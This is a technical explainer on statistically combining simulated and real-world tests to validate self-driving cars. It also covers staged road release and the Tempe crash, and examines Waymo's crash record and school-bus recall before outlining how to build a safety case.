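Suppose developers want to know the average smallest gap between their car and a hesitating pedestrian. They draw 2,000 scenarios at random from the operational profile, simulate all of them, and repeat 100 on the track:

| Scenarios | Average simulated gap | Average real gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,900 run only in simulation | 5.0 m | Unknown |
| 100 matched runs | 4.9 m | 4.1 m |

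Pooling the 1,900 simulated gaps with the 100 real ones gives an average of 4.96 metres. But the matched runs suggest that the simulator overstates the gap by about 0.8 metres, and the pooled average keeps 95% of that error because 95% of its data is simulated. More simulated runs would move the average closer to the simulated average of 5 metres.

The developers could use only the track results, which are unbiased, but 100 runs give a fairly wide confidence interval. Scientists face the same choice when they have a few careful measurements and many easily produced predictions from a machine-learning model. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to use both.

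### Correcting the simulated average

Their method starts with the average from the many simulations and adds the average difference between real and simulated results in the matched runs:

estimate = average of extra simulations + average of (real − simulated) in matched runs

For the car, this gives 5.0 + (4.1 − 4.9) = 4.2 metres.

The estimate is unbiased because the simulator's error cancels out. Over many repetitions, the first term averages to the simulator's true mean, and the second to the real mean minus the simulator's mean. Their sum therefore averages to the real mean, however inaccurate the simulator is. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the second term the rectifier. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator".

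The sum can be rearranged as 4.1 + (5.0 − 4.9), which is the track average plus a correction from the simulator. In simulation, the 100 track scenarios had slightly smaller gaps than the other 1,900, so they were probably a little harder than usual, and the estimate rises by 0.1 metres to allow for this. The simulator's predicted gaps can therefore be inaccurate, as long as they differ between harder and easier scenarios in roughly the way the real car's gaps do.

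The variance of the estimate has two parts, for n matched runs and k extra simulations:

variance = Var(real − simulated) / n + Var(simulated) / k

If the simulator overstates every gap by exactly 0.8 metres, its error never varies, so correcting for it adds no uncertainty to the combined estimate. If it overstates some gaps by 3 metres and understates others by 2, the correction is uncertain, and the combined estimate may be less precise than the track average alone.

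### Choosing how much to rely on the simulator

Developers can avoid most of this risk by applying only part of the adjustment. Statisticians call the method control variates. A control variate is a cheap measurement that correlates with the expensive one. With R for a real result, S for a simulated one and β for the weight, the estimate becomes:

estimate = average R + β × (average S in extra simulations − average S in matched runs)

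A weight of 0 ignores the simulator, and a weight of 1 gives the formula from the previous section. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, because the two simulated averages have the same expected value. The variance is:

Var(R)/n − 2β Cov(R, S)/n + β² Var(S) × (1/n + 1/k)

The first term is the variance of the real results alone. The second is the gain from the simulator's agreement with reality, and the third is the noise that the simulator adds. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the best weight:

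β = [k/(k + n)] × Cov(R, S) / Var(S)

Substituting this weight gives the result that Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, prove for testing autonomous systems:

variance = real-only variance × (1 − [k/(k + n)] ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results, from −1 to 1. With 100 matched runs and 1,900 extra simulations, k/(k + n) is 0.95. If ρ is 0.8, the variance falls to 1 − 0.95 × 0.64 = 39% of its value with real tests alone, so the combined estimate is as precise as one from 100/0.392, or about 255, real tests. The table compares the best weight with a weight of 1, assuming that real and simulated results have equal variance.

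| Correlation | Real tests that 100 matched runs are worth, weight of 1 | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 69 | 109 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 131 |
| 0.8 | 221 | 255 |
| 0.95 | 655 | 701 |

Each track run in the GoMentum experiment took two and a half person-hours. At that rate, the 155 tests saved at a correlation of 0.8 would have taken nearly 400 person-hours.

By the same formula, running twenty times as many extra simulations would raise the 255 only to about 277. Improving the simulator until the correlation reached 0.9 would raise it to 434, and doubling the number of matched runs would raise it to 475. According to a similar rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), predictions reduce the required sample by about the share of the variation they explain, which is ρ² here.

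### Savings in driving and walking tests

Luo and colleagues tested their method on real driving logs from intersections. A simulator reconstructed 138 recorded scenes, and the same driving software controlled the real and simulated cars. The researchers ran 781 additional simulations. The combined estimate of the smallest distance to another vehicle had 82.9% less variance than the estimate from the real results alone. Matching that variance without simulation would have taken 807 real samples.

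This is close to the most any simulator could have achieved. Even with perfect correlation, each simulated run can count for no more than one real run, so the limit was 138 + 781 = 919. The measured correlation was 0.995, which may be unusually high because the simulated car probably stayed close to the recorded path. A new software version that drove differently could produce a lower correlation. The experiment also measured ordinary distances, not collisions.

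The result was very different for a four-legged robot. The researchers commanded it to move at various speeds and measured how closely it followed the commands over two seconds, in 200 matched runs and 400 extra simulations. The correlation was only 0.07, and the variance fell by about 0.3%.

The researchers then trained a model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but training used 50 of the 200 matched runs, leaving 150 for the estimate. The variance was about 6% lower than with real tests alone. Luo and colleagues say that matching the improvement without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but that figure leaves out the matched runs used for training. A 6% reduction in variance corresponds to only about 13 extra tests.

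Training on other data avoids this problem. In one experiment, researchers combined closed-loop simulations with open-loop ones, which need less compute, and trained the model partly on other types of traffic scene. For one measure of path error near long vehicles, 350 closed-loop runs combined with open-loop runs gave the same precision as 715 closed-loop runs alone. Using the trained model reduced the number of closed-loop runs needed to 303.

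### Savings with a robot arm

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up and places objects. Their method, SureSim, used 60 matched runs at a time, drawn from tests with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They generated a 3D model of each object from a single photograph.

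| Robot software | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to put a tomato on a plate | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose model, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General-purpose model, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

The last two rows differ only in whether the tests included a fourth starting position, which was harder both in reality and in simulation. Much of the correlation of 0.59 therefore came from the difference between that position and the others. Among the three easier positions, the simulator could not predict which attempts would succeed. Similarly, if car developers pooled results from empty roads and busy crossings, the simulated results might correlate well with the real ones overall but not help estimate how the car performs at busy crossings.

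Badithela and colleagues also improved the correlation without extra physical tests. The robot's software makes some random choices, so they used the same random seed for the simulated and real runs. For each real run, they averaged 20 simulated runs that started within a 2-centimetre square around the real starting point. Averaging helps because a small difference in position can turn a successful grasp into a failed one.

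### Doing without matched runs

Developers can't always match a physical test to a simulation. They may have tested an older software version on the road and a newer one in simulation, or they may not have been able to measure exactly where everything was in the physical test. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the matching simulation with a neural network that predicts the real result from a description of the scenario, such as a camera image and the car's speed. Developers can train the network on simulations, tests of older versions or tests in another country. The estimate is the network's average prediction over many scenarios, plus its average error on real tests not used in training.

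In one experiment, researchers had tested driving software in the United States and wanted to estimate how accurately it planned its path in Germany. Using the American results reduced the variance of the German estimate by 15–20%, so 100 German tests gave an estimate as precise as about 118 to 125 would have given without the American results.

Another X4Val experiment used 1,000 results from each of five older versions of the software to help estimate the performance of the newest, which had only 200. This reduced the variance by 38.4%, making the estimate about as precise as one from 325 results on the newest version alone. The experiment used closed-loop simulation in place of real driving. After every update, developers have few results from the new version and many from older ones. X4Val doesn't require them to assume that the new version is no worse than the old ones, because only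 results from the new version are used in the correction. If the old results are misleading, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased.

The method has drawbacks besides the smaller gains. Developers have to train and check a network. They also need many extra scenarios from the place where the car will operate (86,848 in the German experiment), although they don't have to test the car in them. The confidence intervals are approximate and become accurate only with large samples.

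*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) avoids this last problem by using simulators only to guide bets on the real results. For every possible value of the real average, an imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets against that value before each real test. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. The method rejects every value against which the gambler reaches £20, and the remaining values form a 95% confidence interval.

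The confidence interval is valid even if the simulator is bad, but it stays wide; a good simulator narrows it faster by helping the method choose winning bets. Testers can also look at the results after every run and stop whenever they like, which would invalidate most ordinary confidence intervals. The intervals were on average about 52% narrower than those from nine other methods, which did not include SureSim, but only 10% narrower after ten or fewer real trials.

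### Too few matched runs

The best weight depends on the correlation between simulated and physical results, which developers have to estimate from the matched runs. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) add an adjustable weight to prediction-powered inference in *PPI++* and say that their intervals always improve on those from real data alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that this guarantee holds only for large samples. With few matched runs, an error in the weight can lose more precision than the simulator adds.

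They prove that, for normally distributed results and plenty of simulations, the method helps only if the absolute value of the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of matched runs. This threshold is about 0.35 for ten matched runs and 0.10 for 100. For the walking robot's 200 runs, it is 0.07, almost exactly the correlation that Luo and colleagues measured.

Small samples can also make the confidence interval too narrow when the same data are used to choose the weight and to calculate the uncertainty. In a test on protein data with 20 real measurements and a correlation of 0.81, Mani and colleagues found that such intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. The usual remedy is to split the data in half, choose the weight on one half, apply it to the other, then swap the halves and average the results.

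Badithela and colleagues make a related criticism of Sim2Val. Its interval relies on an estimated variance, which can be too low when there are few matched runs. When they tested the method with one simulator standing in for reality, its intervals could become less reliable as they added simulations. SureSim uses intervals that are valid for any number of runs, provided every score lies between known limits.

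### Tests that over-represent difficult cases

All these methods assume that the real tests and the extra simulations are random samples of the same situations. But developers often choose situations for track tests because they look dangerous or because the simulator might get them wrong. Luo and colleagues name this as a limitation of Sim2Val.

Suppose the simulator overstates the gap by 1.5 metres in close encounters and by 0.2 metres in all others. Close encounters make up 5% of actual use but half of the track tests. The average correction from the track tests is 0.85 metres, but the correct one is 0.05 × 1.5 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.27 metres. The combined estimate would therefore understate the car's average gap by almost 60 centimetres. If the developers had avoided close encounters on the track, the estimate would overstate the gap instead.

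Developers who know how common each group is can calculate the correction separately for each group and weight it by that group's share of actual use, much as importance sampling does for individual scenarios. They can also choose the physical tests at random from the simulated scenarios, as in SureSim's standard procedure, but fully random selection is hard. Badithela and colleagues had physical copies of only about 120 objects, so they took most of the extra simulated objects from online collections and removed those with no real counterpart. If the remaining objects were harder to grasp than the real ones, the estimate would be too low.

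### Why a good average says little about rare harm

Sim2Val, SureSim and X4Val estimate averages, which can hide rare collisions. For example, an average gap of 4.2 metres could describe a car that leaves about 4.3 metres in 98% of encounters and hits the pedestrian in the other 2%. Prediction-powered inference can also estimate quantiles, such as the gap that the car falls below in 5% of encounters. But only about five of 100 matched runs would fall below that gap, and probably none would fall below the gap that marks the worst one in 10,000 encounters.

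A failure rate is also an average, with each failure counted as 1 and each safe run as 0, so developers can use the same formulas for failures, but the result can be badly misleading when failures are rare. Suppose the car never fails in 100 matched runs, on the track or in simulation, and fails twice in the 1,900 extra simulations. Every matched difference is zero, so the correction is zero and appears to have no uncertainty. The standard interval for the failure rate then reaches only 0.25%. Yet by the zero-failure rule, 100 safe track runs are compatible with a real failure rate of up to 3%, twelve times as high. The interval is too narrow because the calculation assumes the simulator matches reality on failures, when the matched runs showed agreement only on safe runs.

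*Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports a similar problem with a related method. On a dataset of rare events, the method's intervals missed the true value far too often when there were few real labels.

Even with a good simulator, matched testing would not be enough to assess the risk of death. It would take 550 million death-free scenarios to show that a system matches the 2013 US death rate. If a correlation of 0.8 and unlimited simulation reduced that number by 64%, developers would still need about 198 million matched runs. These methods are more useful for quantities that vary in every run, such as braking delay or stopping distance.

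### Risk estimation fidelity

Zhao and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on scenario-based testing, address failure rates directly. They ask whether a simulator gives nearly the same failure rate as reality, and call this property risk estimation fidelity. A simulator has it if:

Pr(|simulated estimate − real estimate| < ε) > 1 − α

Here ε is the largest acceptable difference and 1 − α is the required confidence. The method doesn't need matched runs, but both sets of scenarios have to represent actual use, and testers have to estimate both rates the same way.

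The difference between the estimates comes from chance variation in both samples and from the simulator's bias, which more testing cannot reduce.

In an invented example, Zhao and colleagues count near misses as failures and allow a difference of 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The real sample has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4%.

| Simulated sample | Near misses | Simulated rate | Confidence that the difference is within 2 points |
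|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 scenarios | 45 | 2.25% | 83% |
| 4,000 scenarios | 102 | 2.55% | 91% |
| 2,000 scenarios, improved simulator | 58 | 2.9% | Just over 95% |

The extra simulations in the second row helped mainly because the simulated rate happened to be closer to the real one. If the simulated rate had stayed at 2.25%, the confidence would have risen only to 84%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios.

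The improved simulator passes, so the testers run it 50,000 times and estimate its near-miss rate at between 2.7% and 3.0%. The test allows a gap of 2 percentage points between the simulated and real rates, so the real rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 5%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that testers still need separate evidence that the simulator matches real operation, beyond its agreement with the original sample.

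The procedure also lets testers check an adjusted simulator against the same 500 scenarios again, although new road data would be a fairer test.

For rare harm, the check can become meaningless. If the true failure rate is one in a million, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly include no failures, and a simulator that can't produce failures would match them perfectly. Zhao and colleagues warn of this. They say that failing the check is a good indication that the simulator is inaccurate or the sample is unrepresentative, but passing does not prove the simulator is accurate. Their example also relies on a normal approximation that breaks down when failures are rare.

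They also identify other weaknesses in the definition. A simulator can have the right overall failure rate but get the types of failure wrong, for example by exaggerating the danger to pedestrians and understating the danger to cyclists. The definition treats false confidence and false alarms as equally bad. It also uses an absolute difference, and a tolerance of 2 percentage points is useless when the failure rate is one in a million.

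Zhao and colleagues suggest replacing the check with a Bayesian one that also considers the quality of the simulator's physical models and development. For example, testers would try to establish a 95% probability that the car fails no more often in reality than in simulation. They could then carry evidence over from the simulator to the real car, using the same reasoning as from an old software version to a new one. Zhao and colleagues have not yet worked out this calculation, and it would need good evidence about how the simulator behaves in situations where the real car has not yet failed.

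## Moving to supervised use and staged release, and learning from field data

Track tests can't show how often each situation occurs in traffic or how strangers react to the car. Developers learn this on public roads, where a mistake can injure people who never agreed to be in a test. They limit the danger by releasing the car in stages, each giving the software more control or exposing it to more situations.

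### Four stages after the track

| Stage | New evidence | Who bears the risk | Reasons to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running: a person drives while the software plans but controls nothing | How the software responds to live sensor data in ordinary traffic | The same people as in normal driving | The software misses someone for whom the driver braked |
| Safety operator: the software drives and a person can take over | How the car moves in traffic and how others react to it | The operator and the public | An inattentive operator, or a takeover that probably prevented a crash |
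| No operator, in a small area | What happens when nobody corrects the car | Passengers and the public in that area | An avoidable injury, or a traffic violation that keeps recurring |
| Larger area and fleet, higher speeds, worse weather | Rare faults, and performance in the new conditions | Many more people | A new kind of failure, or a higher failure rate than before |

In silent running, developers compare the software's plan with what the driver did. Suppose the software would have braked at 300 of 10,000 crossings where the driver kept going. Some of these cases will be false detections, but in others the driver may have taken a risk, so someone has to review them. This is still an open-loop test, so it can't show how an encounter would have ended if the software had been driving.

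When a safety operator supervises the software, its decisions affect what happens next until the operator takes over. After a takeover, developers can simulate how the encounter would have continued, but the result is only as accurate as the simulator. The number of takeovers is a poor measure of safety on its own, because a cautious operator takes over more often than a relaxed one.

Removing the operator reveals problems that operators had been preventing. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* argues that driverless operation exposes situations that operators or simulations may hide. For example, an operator who hears a siren will probably pull over early, so the developers never learn that the car would have stayed in the emergency vehicle's way. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells driverless rides, but its later trouble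 with emergency crews supports the argument.

An injury does not always justify going back a stage. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and the US road safety regulator opened an investigation (NHTSA, 2026). After a collision like this, developers have to find out whether a careful driver would have avoided it, and it makes sense to restrict the service near schools until they know.

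When developers expand a service, changing one condition at a time makes problems easier to trace. If a car starts driving in a new city, in snow and on faster roads in the same month, and then fails more often, developers will struggle to tell which change was responsible. Changes made separately are also easier to reverse. Waymo suspended its freeway service in 2026 after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

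### The Tempe death and the limits of supervision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Bus & Motorcoach News reports that an operator sat behind the wheel but had been looking down towards her phone.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). The software first classified her as a vehicle, then reclassified her several times, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Its design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". A test programme with the same omission would have placed pedestrians only at crossings, and the car could have passed it.

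At the speed limit of 45 mph, a car travels 113 metres in 5.6 seconds. A driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 7.5 m/s² needs about 47 metres to stop. So an attentive operator could probably have stopped in time, even if she had noticed Herzberg three seconds after the radar did.

People tend to stop watching a machine that usually works, which researchers call automation complacency. At 25 mph, an operator has to act about every 24 minutes if the car needs help every 10 miles, but only every 400 hours on average if it needs help every 10,000 miles.

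Better software can therefore make supervised testing more dangerous. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the operator catches 99% of them, leaving one uncorrected mistake per 100,000 miles. If the software then becomes ten times better but the operator, now bored, catches only 80%, the rate of uncorrected mistakes doubles to one per 50,000 miles. Developers need to measure how attentive their operators are instead of assuming that they catch a fixed share of mistakes.

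The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), also lists Uber's failure to guard against complacency among the contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one five months before the crash, and its Arizona test programme had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff, according to Streetsblog (2019).

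Uber later returned to two operators per car and began monitoring their attention in real time. A second operator helps only if the two don't become complacent together, so the monitoring is probably the more important change. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to require companies that test such cars to submit safety self-assessments, and the agency replied the following March (NHTSA, 2020).

### Waymo's driverless record

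Waymo has published the largest record of driving without an operator. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) covers its results up to September 2025, when the company reported about a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers would have had. By the end of June 2026, the distance driven without an operator had grown to 271.3 million miles. The table gives approximate counts calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

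| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |

The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. The Waymo and human data both include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

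The benchmark counts crashed vehicles, not crashes, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. This makes the comparison with Waymo fair, because Waymo's record includes every crash involving one of its cars. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet's record with the lower figure would make the fleet look worse than it is.

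Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the adjustment. The figures for serious injuries and airbags aren't adjusted this way.

The result for serious injuries is based on only three crashes. If the human benchmark is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to assess deaths separately. Adie Tomer of the Brookings Institution told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the fatality rate of self-driving cars "is already much lower", a claim that goes beyond Waymo's own analysis.

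One objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. Swiss Re and Waymo addressed the age of the cars in a study of insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent models. Both comparisons still included drunk drivers.

The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, and none of the cities has much snow. It also combines data from every software version since the driverless service began, so it provides little evidence about the latest one.

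Waymo's mix of injury crashes still differs from that of human drivers. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 169. Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes and about a sixth of the human ones.

Waymo publishes its list of crashes so that others can repeat the calculation, and its method passed peer review in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Critics in Austin have focused on behaviour that crash counts leave out. Between 2023 and March 2026, the city logged 230 problems with self-driving cars, including collisions, near misses, and cars that blocked traffic or ignored police officers. Tray Gober, an injury lawyer there, told The Texas Tribune that self-driving cars will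 reduce crashes but are not ready yet.

Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its own car, to match the police data. If one of its cars stops in a bad place, the comparison doesn't include a collision between two other drivers trying to avoid it, or a delay it causes to an ambulance.

### Driving past stopped school buses

In the United States, a school bus that is loading children flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on a folding arm. Other drivers generally have to stay stopped until the bus driver retracts the sign. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

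Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature that moved the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus, so the car drove on. Neither the feature nor the prediction software had caused this problem before.

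Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case from 22 September. On the same date in Atlanta, a car stopped for a bus, then drove around the front of the bus and past children getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related police citations and no collisions.

Limited road testing could easily have missed this fault. The 12 citations came in about seven weeks, while Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, or about one citation per 1.2 million miles. If Waymo had first installed the release on 5% of its fleet, it would have waited an average of 12 weeks for a citation. Monitoring for early departures instead of citations would have revealed the problem sooner.

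The recall filing does not describe the school-bus tests that the August release had passed, so the scenario may have been missing or too short. The car would have passed a simulation that ended when it stopped, because it made its mistake afterwards. The filing does point to a problem with the requirements, because two rules conflicted. The remedy was to stop the software from prioritizing clearing the way over waiting for the bus.

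The update did not end the violations. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a loading bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the Michigan-based assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. A test that gave the driving software correct answers from the assistant would have missed this failure. The system under test should have included the assistant, the image they saw and the time they had to answer. US Senator Markey (2026) found that companies' standards and qualifications for these assistants vary widely.

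In November 2026, the regulator began examining whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo finished installing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The update may have fixed the software fault but left other causes. Waymo collected data on Austin's school buses in December 2025, apparently to improve how its cars recognised the signals, which suggests perception may also have been a problem.

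The company may also have tested against the wrong standard. It said the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*. But five human drivers illegally passed the same bus on 12 January, so a car could be better than the average driver and still break the law regularly. A police official for Austin's schools told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, while Waymo's cars kept offending. Unlike one driver's bad habit, a software fault can affect the whole fleet until an update removes it.

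The school district asked Waymo in November 2025 to stop operating while pupils were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused. Pausing during those hours would have been a small step back in the staged release, and would have protected the children whether the problem came from prediction, perception or a remote assistant.

### Getting in the way of emergency crews

On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting in Austin, and the ambulance had to take another route. A police officer drove the car away within two minutes of arriving. Local officials said the obstruction had not significantly affected the response.

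NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers in July that such incidents had become a pattern. Driverless cars had entered active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. The regulator called this a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a design that is inadequate even when nothing malfunctions. It rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases.

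Waymo had planned for encounters with emergency crews in general, since it trained crews to deal with its cars. Its tests may have left out some details or simulated them wrongly, because flares, smoke and an officer's hand signals are hard to model. The regulator's letter does not give the cause of each incident.

A wrong requirement could explain the blocked ambulances. A car that stops when it is unsure will usually avoid a collision, so it will pass a test that counts only collisions. A better test would also require it to clear a lane within, say, ten seconds. The Austin procedure worked because an officer was free to move the car, but Jonathan Morrison, who heads the regulator, said that crews don't bring extra people to move cars. His agency is planning behavioural standards for driverless cars and tests to check compliance.

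### Turning one event into many tests

After the Tempe crash, Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. Checking the software against the crash was necessary, but the check covered only one pedestrian on one road. By the zero-failure calculation, a single pass is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95% in similar situations. The evidence is even weaker if engineers adjusted the software until it passed.

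Developers can learn much more from a field event by reconstructing it in simulation. For the Austin school bus, the reconstruction would have to include the assistant's wrong answer, and they would run the old software in it first. If the simulated car does not drive off as the real one did, the reconstruction lacks whatever caused the failure, and a pass with the new software does not show that the failure is fixed.

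They would then state the requirement, which is that the car stays stopped until the lights and stop arm are inactive, and vary the conditions that might affect it:

| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Car's approach | Behind the bus, oncoming, from a side street |
| How long the bus waits | 10, 30, 60 or 120 seconds |
| Other drivers | All wait, some pass the bus, one sounds the horn |
| View of the stop arm | Clear, partly hidden, in low sun |
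| Remote assistant | Not asked, answers correctly, answers wrongly, answers late |

These values give 432 concrete scenarios. The developers should reserve some of them for the final check and not show them to the engineers who repair the software. They can repeat a few on a track with a real bus, since a simulator may show the stop arm too clearly.

The tests also need cases in which the car should move. Otherwise, software that waited forever behind every parked bus would pass them all. The hardest case may be an ambulance that comes up behind the car while a school bus is loading, because a fix that makes the car more likely to wait could also make it more likely to block the ambulance.

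The whole set then becomes a regression test for every new version, including versions not intended to change how the car treats buses. The August release shows why those versions need testing too, because its engineers had changed a general prediction method.

Waymo has automated much of this process. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes the company's Critic, a program that searches driving records for poor behaviour. Waymo generates better alternatives, trains the driving software on them and tests the retrained software in simulation, where the Critic checks it again. However, the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same AI model. If that model does not recognise a school bus's partly hidden stop arm, the car may drive on and the Critic may not flag the error. Reports from bus cameras, police and schools are valuable because they don't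 depend on the model.

The last check is whether the repair works in traffic. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and citations depend on someone recording the violation. Counting encounters with loading buses would give clearer evidence. If the old software drove off in one of every 500 encounters, about 1,500 encounters in a row without a violation would show, with 95% confidence, that the new version does so less often.

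## Building the safety case and judging it

In a safety case, developers explain how recordings, simulations, track runs and driving records together support one claim. They divide the claim into smaller ones, give evidence for each and record what remains uncertain. An assessor who took no part in the testing can then check the reasoning.

### A safety case for the hesitating pedestrian

Suppose developers want to start driving ten cars on public roads, each with a safety operator. Their top claim is that on dry roads in daylight, software version 7 would hit a hesitating pedestrian in at most one of 10,000 right-turn encounters if the operator did nothing. The claim and figures in this example are invented.

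If each car covers 50,000 miles a year and has such an encounter every 50 miles, the ten cars will have 10,000 encounters a year. The claim therefore allows about one mistake a year that the operator would have to catch.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt left open |
|---|---|---|
| The tested encounters resemble those on the cars' routes | All 3,000 recorded encounters match a type of behaviour in the simulator | Up to 0.1% of encounters could be of a type that nobody has recorded |
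| The simulator predicts the gap between car and pedestrian to within 60 centimetres | Measurements of the camera, computer and brakes, and a list of the conditions they cover | Nobody can list every image feature that affects the camera network |
| The simulated car always stays more than 60 centimetres away | No failures in 30,000 encounters drawn at random from the operational profile | The real car may have failures that the simulator cannot produce |
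| The real car does what the simulator predicted | 36 track runs, all within 60 centimetres of the prediction | Larger errors could still occur in up to 8% of runs, and the dummy does not react to the car |
| The company would notice if the top claim were wrong | Monitoring software flagged all 60 near misses that engineers staged | It could still miss 5% of near misses, or more if real ones are harder to recognise |

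Together, the sub-claims support a limit on the collision rate. If the simulated gap is never wrong by more than 60 centimetres, a car that always stays further than that from the pedestrian in simulation would not touch the pedestrian in reality. If the car does this in 30,000 simulated runs without exception, the zero-failure rule puts the collision rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, provided that the simulated encounters are representative.

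The first row shows that this is not yet enough, because unrecorded types of behaviour could make up 0.1% of encounters, ten times the collision rate that the top claim allows. The developers therefore need another sub-claim, that the car copes with nearly all unfamiliar behaviour, for example by stopping early when it cannot predict what a person will do. A summary saying the car had passed 30,000 simulated runs and 36 track runs would have hidden this gap.

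Monitoring limits how long a wrong claim can go unnoticed, though it does not make a collision less likely in any one encounter. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the ten cars would make a mistake that needed the operator to intervene about every five weeks, and near misses would probably be more frequent.

The developers have to choose measurements that warn of danger before anyone is hurt. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises research the European Commission presented in October 2026, which used a driving dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. That distance would not warn of a pedestrian at the kerb, so the developers would need to find and test a similar measure for people on foot.

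### Where the argument fails without a credible simulator

Without evidence that the simulator is accurate, the 30,000 runs show only how the simulated car behaves. Suppose the camera, computer and brake models are all slightly too favourable, and the real car needs 1.5 metres more to stop than the simulated one. If the simulated car stopped less than 1.5 metres from the pedestrian in 600 of the 30,000 runs, the real car would hit a pedestrian in about 2% of encounters, which is 200 times the rate in the top claim.

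A few track runs would reveal an error that is always this large, but an error that occurs only in some encounters is harder to find. After 36 accurate runs, larger errors could still affect up to 8% of encounters, and the car might hit the pedestrian in any of them. Counting these runs therefore cannot rule out a collision rate of 8%, which is 800 times the claimed limit. To lower that figure to one in 10,000 by counting alone, the developers would need about 30,000 accurate track runs, enough to make the simulator nearly unnecessary. At 20 minutes each, the runs would take 10,000 hours, or well over a year of testing day and night.

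Trust in the simulator therefore has to come mostly from knowing why it is accurate. For braking, engineers can calculate how far off the stopping point could be. They have no comparable calculation for the camera network, so an assessor should examine that part of the argument most closely. An assessment under ISO/PAS 34506 can add evidence about how the developers built and used the complete simulator.

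### What the United Nations rules require

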